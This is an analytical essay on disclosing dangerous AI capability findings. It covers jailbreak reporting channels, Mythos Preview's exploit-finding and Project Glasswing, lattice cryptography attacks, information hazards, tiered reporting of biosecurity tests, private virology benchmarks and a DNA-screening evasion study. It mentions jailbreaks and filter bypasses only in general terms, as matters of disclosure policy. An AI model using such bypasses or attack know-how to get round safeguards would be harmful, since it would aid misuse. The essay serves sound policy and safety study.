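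Anthropic has gone further, but only for cyberattacks. It set up a new reporting channel after the US government shut down access to its model Claude Fable 5 within days of launch over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. It also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a public scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

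Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because it came under more pressure over cyber. Another reason may be that somebody who obtains dangerous biological information through a jailbreak still has it after the developer fixes the filter. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret permanently, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

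In the longer term they want an independent clearing house that grades reports, alerts every affected company and sets an embargo. One piece of it already exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems to CERT's coordination centre, but it can only help if AI companies respond to them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

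The case of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the closest real counterpart to CDDC's cyber scenario. A developer testing its own model found that the model could build exploits, discussed this with US officials and let defenders use it before attackers had anything similar. Many partners had been working with it for several weeks before the public announcement on 7 April 2026.

Anthropic chose the defenders itself, unlike the developer in the scenario. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose projects would have to handle many of the resulting reports.

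Anthropic published a lot about the capability. Carlini and colleagues reported the results, the general set-up and the cost of the searches. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, and the run that found its 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Maintainers can see from these figures that they can expect many more reports, and attackers can see that such searches are affordable. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026), the long document that normally accompanies a new model, on the same day, even though most people could not use the model. AISI published its own tests, so readers did not have to rely only on the developer.

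Anthropic held back the model and the details of the unpatched flaws. Its evidence for those flaws was the hashes described earlier. One is the hash of a document describing a flaw in an unnamed program that runs several virtual computers on a single machine. Until Anthropic releases the document behind a hash, readers have to trust that it describes a real and serious flaw.

In separate evidence from Carlini and colleagues, security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. This is encouraging, but Anthropic hired the contractors and sends them the findings it considers most serious, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands still waiting for review.

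The group of defenders has grown quickly. By June, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a wider programme, which has three levels of access and lets qualified security professionals apply.

The 10,000 flaws also have to be checked and fixed, however, and human reviewers and maintainers work much more slowly than the model. That is why so few of its early findings had a patch in April. Anthropic has also acknowledged that disclosed flaws lag behind what its models can do, so anyone who judges AI by public flaws will underestimate its abilities. This is a drawback of responsible reporting, and the published test results partly correct for it.

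### The lattice results

Anthropic's next major disclosures were about mathematics, where defenders may have no faulty program to patch. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so organisations have started to replace it with post-quantum cryptography. The main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use problems about these grids that are very hard to solve without the secret key, which makes them easy.

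The first case, in July 2026, went much like an ordinary software disclosure. Researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a lattice-based method for signing digital messages that the US standards agency NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the attack on 28 July and noted that it affected no system in production. HAWK's designers, who had already helped verify the result, withdrew their scheme from NIST's competition the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's small team could decide to give it up, and no customers needed to replace it.

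The November results affected a whole family of methods. Anthropic sent them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them on 30 November, the same day CIRG released its review. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the group was new and had 21 members, and researchers had been speculating for days about a "bombshell" in encryption. Nobody has shown that the rumours came from a reviewer, but they spread before anyone could check them.

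It is less clear when the government heard. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shared research with the government, but that research may have been separate findings about encryption already in use. NIST released its own assessment on 3 December, three days after publication.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the main result, a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, is important in theory but far from practical. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack takes about n^(p(k) log n) steps, where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components and p(k) is a polynomial in k. If k is fixed and n grows, the attack gets harder much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k, which increases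 the exponent. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far out of reach.

CIRG thinks somebody will probably improve the attack soon, but that nobody yet knows whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level they can, and build systems that let them switch cryptographic methods quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) also told readers of the security company Trail of Bits' blog that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

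The two weeks' notice was useful even though nobody had anything to patch. Without the review, people might have read "new quantum attack on lattices", postponed their move to ML-KEM, and kept using older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily. CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack, and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are good news in cryptography because people trust a method that many capable attackers have failed to break.

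### No vendor and no patch

The obvious objection to telling defenders first is that a capability has no single vendor and no patch. If a model can write exploits, its developer can restrict that model but can't stop another company from building one like it. Early warnings will also tend to go to large companies and governments, which can protect themselves while the information is kept secret from everyone else.

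A second cryptographic case, made public in early December 2026, tests this objection better than the lattice papers do. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, no vendor can repair it, and organisations have to switch to different cryptography. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said they looked for weaknesses because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act."

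Defenders could use the time to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up as well. Defenders could follow this advice without knowing how the attack works. But switching now can't protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

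The complaint about insiders is harder to answer. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the government did not say which methods were affected, and the experts who knew were apparently sworn to secrecy. Cloudflare's head said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume the worst about the two main methods behind web encryption. Those who had not been briefed had to guess which methods were affected. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change without enough planning or testing and take important systems offline.

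The guesses may also have been quite good. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the new advice with the NSA's standing recommendations and concluded, within hours, that one widely used family of methods was probably broken or much weaker than thought. Neither company has confirmed this, but it suggests a limit to private notice about mathematical flaws. It is hard to tell millions of people what to replace without hinting at where the problem lies, and a hint was also enough for skilled readers in the PHP case.

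The choice of coordinator matters too. CDDC asked for an impartial office that everyone involved trusts, but the NSA, which has said the most, also breaks other countries' codes. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard it as hostile, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. He also cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed conditions for resuming it, including security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. If the report is correct, a company that voluntarily reports a weakness may lose control over its later research, which would give other companies a reason not to report.

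Advocates can reasonably reply that unequal notice is still better than none. A bank's customers benefit when the bank prepares early, even if they get no warning themselves. The reply is strongest where a few well-informed organisations protect many others, as cloud providers do, and weakest for a school or small hospital that runs its own systems. Schools and hospitals like these would be better off if officials published the warning and protective advice to everyone at once and kept only the method private.

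Early notice also needs an end date, which is easier to set for a software flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their disclosure deadlines because others can now find the same flaws so quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI also stress that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, but they have not said when they will publish the weaknesses, and there will be no patch on which to base the date. The two companies could wait until most important systems have changed methods, which might take years, or announce a fixed date now and risk that some systems won't be ready.

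## The case for withholding details

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication. Advocates of withholding, whose main example is biology, would restrict some details to vetted readers indefinitely, because nobody can fix the weaknesses those details reveal and an attacker could still exploit them years later.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this position. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, lists dozens of ways in which spreading true information can lead to harm, and three of these information hazards are relevant to AI tests:

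- **Data hazard.** Specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough, because a capable team can work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it.
- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, but somebody points out how important it is. People who want to do harm have countless options, and experts who publicly worry about one of them make the choice easier.

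A transcript of a successful attack is a data hazard. The announcement that a model can carry out such an attack may be an idea hazard, and a table ranking models by how well they do it may be an attention hazard. Advocates of openness often argue that a score contains no instructions, which is a good answer to worries about data hazards but not to worries about idea or attention hazards.

Bostrom catalogues possible harms without estimating how common they are, and he does not conclude that people should keep more secrets. He says that the best response is often to do nothing. Clumsy suppression can backfire. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, it became a bestseller. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so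 outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy.

### Is software a good guide?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers could build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

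Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object that both sides borrowed from computer security without checking whether its lessons fit. They list the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. These factors give quite different answers for a typical software flaw and for an AI model's ability to give expert laboratory advice:

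| Factor | Typical software flaw | Model that gives expert laboratory advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find and attackers share them | Perhaps, if the model is public, but they may not be able to judge its advice |
| Can attackers understand and apply it? | Easily with exploit code, less easily with a description | A score gives them little to apply, an elicitation recipe much more |
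| Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Yes, a patch can reveal the flaw | Partly, since a list of topics to block also shows which topics matter |
| Would defenders have known anyway? | Often not, because a program can have many hidden flaws | The developer probably would, but DNA suppliers and health agencies might not |
| How many more people will work on a solution? | The vendor's engineers, and sometimes volunteers | Safety staff, DNA suppliers and vaccine researchers, who need more time and money |
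| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Filters can block answers, but the ability remains and some diseases have no vaccine |
| How hard is it to spread the solution? | Often an automatic update | Easy for a closed model's filters, slow and expensive for vaccines |

Shevlane and Dafoe put a lot of weight on whether anyone can repair the weakness. They think publication often works for software because programmers can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowledge about nuclear weapons is even less useful for defence, since the design of a uranium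 centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this range depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts, while ready-made code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

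Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could use it. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Their approach is reasonable where a field can agree on a rule, but a developer may have competitors who would ignore it.

They conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only the effects on security, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile for science. They also wrote before AI models could build working exploits, and their examples were mostly fake text and voices. People can patch the software that a model attacks, so the argument is weaker for cyber tests than for biology. But they are a little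 optimistic about patching, given how many phones never received the Stagefright patches.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can't take back findings it has published, and Tse and colleagues make the same point about model weights. This favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is. But waiting can also do permanent harm if an attack succeeds because nobody was warned.

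### Why biology is the hardest case

Some weaknesses come from everyday human habits and can't be patched in a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Weaknesses in the human body are at least as hard to fix. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and even the exceptionally fast first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public.

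Even experts find it difficult to judge how dangerous a biological finding is. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience explained that reviewers who suspect a computer-designed protein is dangerous can't make it in a laboratory to see if it would be an excellent weapon. Their judgement is therefore only an opinion, and experts' opinions on this vary widely.

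Attention hazards are probably also worse in biology. Bostrom gives the example of a public debate about defending against viruses, which might lead an adversary to think viruses are more promising than explosives. A test report could give a much more precise hint by naming the stage of a project at which a model helped most, even if it omitted the model's output. But nobody can tell whether a report gave someone an idea, so attention hazards are almost impossible to measure, and a cautious enough reviewer could use them to justify withholding nearly anything.

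### Three tiers of reporting

AI developers have tried to turn these concerns into rules. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, divides the information from a biological test into three tiers. The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who may read it | What normally belongs in it | What belongs in it depending on the result |
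|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks | The models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis and main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation methods |
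| 3. Private | Those who need it to reduce the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Private datasets and the data used to train a model for the test | Specific weaknesses in a model |

A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model and how. The Forum keeps detailed threat models out of public reports and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. A specific weakness, such as a way to make a model produce hazardous information, can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, for example 12 months.

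Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had brought out a model's best performance, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing general information, such as how many hours the testers spent or whether they gave the model tools.

The most questionable part of the scheme is that the amount a developer discloses depends on the results. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit attackers' access to information, but it also means that the public learns least about the most worrying results. A developer that usually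 publishes its sample tasks and suddenly stops may give away the result anyway.

### The tiers applied to an invented test

Suppose a company tests a model called Heron on 120 questions about failed experiments with baker's yeast. Yeast is harmless, but answering the questions takes practical skill that would also be useful in more dangerous work. The company also asks 40 biology students to plan how to rescue a failed experiment, 20 of them with Heron's help.

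The public report would explain what the company wanted to find out, how it designed both tests and how much laboratory training the students had. It would include a sample question, perhaps about a yeast culture that has stopped growing, and compare Heron's score with experts' scores. It would also state the limitation that planning how to rescue a failing culture is easier than doing it.

Trusted researchers and government agencies would receive the detailed methods, the prompts and tools that raised Heron's score, and the company's account of how someone might misuse this kind of help. The company would share the remaining questions and any practice data only with its evaluators. If a tester found a wording that got past Heron's filters, only people who could help fix the problem would learn it.

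If experts score 60% and Heron scores 30%, the company will want to say that Heron lacks the skill, so it should publish more about its elicitation to show that it tried hard enough. If Heron instead scores 80%, the company might publish the score, its assessment of the risk and the safeguards it has added, but tell only the trusted network which kinds of problem Heron solved best. The public would still know that Heron had outscored the experts.

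### A virology test with private questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is a real test that works in a similar way. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, created it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Its 322 questions are about practical problems in virology laboratories. A typical one describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The questions cover methods with both helpful and harmful uses but exclude openly hazardous material. The developers have described the test publicly but have not published all the questions.

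Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists with doctorates scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The researchers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before the public announcement in April 2025. In response, xAI published a plan that included virology safeguards for future models, and OpenAI said it had added protections against biological risks to its newest models. Anthropic reported its models' scores but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment. The researchers made the main results public but kept the questions private.

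A year later, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's public report gives the scores, the dates of its access and the fact that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters. When the report quotes the model on a sensitive subject, it replaces the details with bracketed descriptions such as "dual-use objective". Readers can follow how quickly models are improving without seeing the questions.

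### Keeping the test useful

Even a harmless test question may need to stay private, because models can memorise published tests, which testers call contamination. A new model could then look more dangerous than its predecessor only because it has memorised the test.

SecureBio keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have learned them in advance. SecureBio also puts canary strings (distinctive pieces of text) into its tests and checks whether tasks have leaked. It withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and reports only summary scores, so that they can't work out which questions their models got wrong and train for them. Its contracts forbid developers from training on any part of the tests.

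Contamination justifies less secrecy than an information hazard does. It is a reason to hide the questions and answers, but not the scores, the number of questions or the experts' results. That reason ends when testers retire a test because models have become too good at it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that developers can publish one example and keep most of the benefit of a private test.

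### The DNA-screening study

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a study in *Science* of the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. Most of this software looks for similarities to known dangerous sequences. The researchers tested whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a harmful protein so that the software no longer recognised it.

Working entirely on computers, researchers generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, predicted which were most likely to keep their function, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. The researchers then worked with the programs' makers on improvements, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function.

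Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that began in late 2023 and followed the example of computer security. The researchers worked confidentially with partners for 10 months to find and fix the weaknesses, and published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements. The study is an exception to the rule that biology can't be patched, because the weaknesses were in software. But the AI design tools are still available, and the study's data and code could help someone look for variants that the improved programs miss.

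For that reason, *Science* agreed to publish the paper without its most sensitive material. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, now controls access to the material. Researchers who request it state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material has several tiers, from low-risk summaries to technical data and working software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

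The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently. The arrangement sets no release date, but the bug-bounty agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised have no comparable plan.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues later retested the improved programs in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They found the programs effective against widely used design tools, but warned that better design tools could defeat them. The conclusions are public, but researchers have to ask IBBIS for the supplementary data.

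Deciding what to withhold was the difficult part. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full transparency while others wanted restraint. Diggans, who worked on the study, told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. Reviewers for EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, agreed more easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Clearer instructions might reduce disagreements elsewhere, but they would also steer reviewers away from the less obvious dangers that most worry advocates of withholding.

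### Who checks the work?

Critics of secrecy reply that nobody can repeat a test without its questions and methods. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that readers can't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning. None of the three company reports it examined included a sample question. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that only question-and-answer benchmarks can be interpreted clearly, because other tests come with too little information to show what the results mean.

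Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment, and disclosure laws already let companies remove trade secrets as well as dangerous details. Some omissions have little to do with safety. For example, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but there was no need to withhold it from the public.

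Advocates of withholding answer that vetted reviewers can check the work, and the virology test offers some evidence for this. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, an outside organisation with access to the questions, later ran both models on the harder version, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement, which SecureBio discovered without having to publish the questions.

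SecureBio was in a strong position because it had helped create the test. Reviewers who depend on a developer for access are easier to influence, so SecureBio has adopted rules to protect its independence. It accepts no payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but they know to what extent. Developers could easily adopt the rule about withheld information in their own reports.

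Vetting also slows down honest researchers and may exclude some of them. Speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules, since a committee may find it easier to approve someone from a famous university. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal to restrict sensitive biological data by level of risk, and suggests that such rules might have covered much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations changed its behaviour. Waiting two weeks for a committee could matter a great deal to someone designing a vaccine during an outbreak, though it would hardly affect someone checking a study of screening software.

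## Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

Advocates of openness expect publication to make companies fix problems sooner, while opponents expect it to bring attacks. For ordinary software, researchers have measured both effects since the early 2000s and found some evidence for each. Separating three events makes their results easier to interpret. Announcing a flaw reveals that it exists and roughly where it is. Releasing a patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Releasing exploit code saves attackers the work of writing their own. Two or three of these events often happen on the same day, so researchers can rarely tell which one caused an attack.

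### Do vendors patch faster?

Schneier argued that vendors fix flaws sooner when their customers know about them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq. They found that, on any given day, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was 137% more likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Publishing at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, perhaps because CERT had good contacts at the vendors and sent them useful analysis. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published a revised version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), with a similar estimate.

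The effect is not obvious in the raw data. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software statistics, plotted how long the flaws in this 2001–2003 data went unpatched. The plot contradicts the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But a simple plot can mislead, because vendors fix severe flaws faster anyway. If finders reported more of the severe flaws privately, private reports would seem to get quicker fixes even if publicity helped. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, which is a good reason to prefer their estimate. Still, nobody assigned flaws to public or private reporting at random, so the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways.

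The estimate is also more than twenty years old. Many vendors had no routine for handling reports then. By 2020, vendors were fixing almost all the flaws Project Zero reported within its deadline, and a vendor that already needs only 20 days to deliver a patch can't deliver it 29 days sooner.

### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it becomes public. They worked for the security company Symantec and had records from 11 million computers that ran its products. Because nobody can search for an unknown flaw, they started with flaws that were already public, listed the malicious files that exploited them, and checked when each file had first appeared on one of the computers.

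Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, and nobody had previously noticed the attacks on 11 of them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average and two and a half years at the longest. Most of them reached only a few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The upper figure is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks, because the starting numbers were tiny. For example, if attackers use a flaw against two computers while it is secret and 2,000 once it is public, attacks have risen a thousandfold. Criminals already knew about all 18 flaws before they were disclosed, so the result doesn't apply directly to a flaw that only an honest researcher has found. Bilge and Dumitras also compared attacks before and after the disclosure date, so they could not separate the effect of the announcement from the effects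 of the patch or of exploit code that spread soon afterwards.

Disclosure also ended the secrecy that the original attackers relied on. While a flaw is secret, there is no patch, and antivirus products can't recognise attacks on it by their usual signatures. Some exploits for secret flaws sold for as much as $250,000 at the time. Disclosure therefore replaced a few attacks that almost nobody could stop with many that an up-to-date computer could usually resist. That change helps a defence company that spies have targeted but harms a household that never installs updates.

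Finding out whether publication itself makes a difference requires comparing flaws that became public in different ways. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015) compares full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the finder told vendors or security companies first. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to notes from a Temple University seminar, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, the firms were clients of a company that managed their security, and the dates of the flaws came from a US government database.

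The first attack came sooner after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, attacks spread faster, and more of the firms were attacked. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders also responded sooner, since attackers give up on methods that no longer work. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

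The inference is plausible, but it is based on alerts rather than observed repairs. An alert also records only an attempt, which may have failed. Equal numbers of alerts can also hide a difference in harm, because a firm suffers a lot from its first successful break-in and gains little if another firm is spared its hundredth attempt. The firms in the study were paying specialists to protect them, so they probably reacted faster than a school or a small shop would have.

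Ransbotham and Mitra also found that full disclosure sped up attacks most when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may deliberately choose busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. This finding matters more now than it did in 2015 because the second half of 2026 has been a very busy period.

### What exploit code adds

A study by Frei, which Bilge and Dumitras summarise, covered flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. Among flaws that vendors patched at some point, 43% had a patch on the day of disclosure. Among flaws with a known exploit, 15% had one by that day, and 94% of the exploits existed within 30 days of disclosure. Most exploit writers therefore seem to have started from the announcement or the patch. However, the exploits came from public archives, and criminals may never have used some of them.

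Householder and colleagues at CERT's coordination centre reported in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020) that only about 4% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within a year. This figure excludes code that criminals keep private and doesn't show who used the public code. But it suggests that public exploits are rare, so a researcher who releases one could make that flaw much more attractive to attackers than thousands of others.

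Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of how the timing of exploit disclosure affects the balance between attackers and defenders. In about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them, and in the other six defenders were ahead. The researchers concluded that the timing can favour either side. The monthly rates are weak evidence that timing caused these differences, though, because some companies don't or can't install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw, no matter when the vendor releases the patch.

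In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer collected 129 open-source attack tools and searched malware samples and security companies' reports for signs of them. Attackers of nearly every kind were using the tools, from ordinary criminals to groups working for governments, but they mostly avoided those that took a lot of understanding to use. Litvak therefore suggested that researchers who publish attack tools could make them harder to adapt, or build in unusual details that defenders can recognise.

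Litvak's study is the best evidence that published attack code reaches criminals, and the spyware built on AhMyth is consistent with it. Litvak did not measure what would have happened without the published tools. Some attackers would have written or bought their own, which could have been harder to detect because no defender had seen the code. The finding about difficult tools is perhaps more useful. It suggests that the less skill a tool requires, the more its release helps attackers, which is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe predicted.

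### Faster attacks in 2026

The people in these studies mostly wrote their exploits by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes what has changed since attackers and researchers started to use AI. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

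Most of this growth came from flaws that were already public. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days made up eight of the monthly total in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting them, the number of flaws that attackers began to exploit after disclosure rose from about 2.5 a month to seven.

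Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches, read announcements and adapt published proofs of concept than to look for new flaws, but their counts can't confirm this. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Disclosures doubled during the year, while the number of exploited flaws rose by about 70% over the 2025 average, so the share of flaws that attackers use may not have risen. Google can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

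Defenders can have only days or hours to act after a flaw is disclosed. Early in 2026 an AI agent run by the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) gives two faster examples. Somebody tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after it was announced, although no exploit code was public. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours. These examples were chosen because they were fast, so they don't show how quickly attackers typically act.

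Madhavapeddy also cites an average from Google's M-Trends report. In 2018 and 2019, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of about 63 days after the patch. The latest average is seven days before the patch. A few zero-days that criminals used in secret for months can produce such an average even if most exploitation starts after the patch. The average is therefore consistent with Google's finding that known flaws account for most of the recent growth.

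Attackers also use AI to find new flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that Google believes AI helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks. That post also promotes Google's AI defence product, so the company has an interest in readers taking the threat seriously.

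Defenders have similar models, but they still have to repair the flaws the models find. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August, Microsoft used the model Mythos Preview to find 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, in April alone. A manager told engineers that the model was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them.

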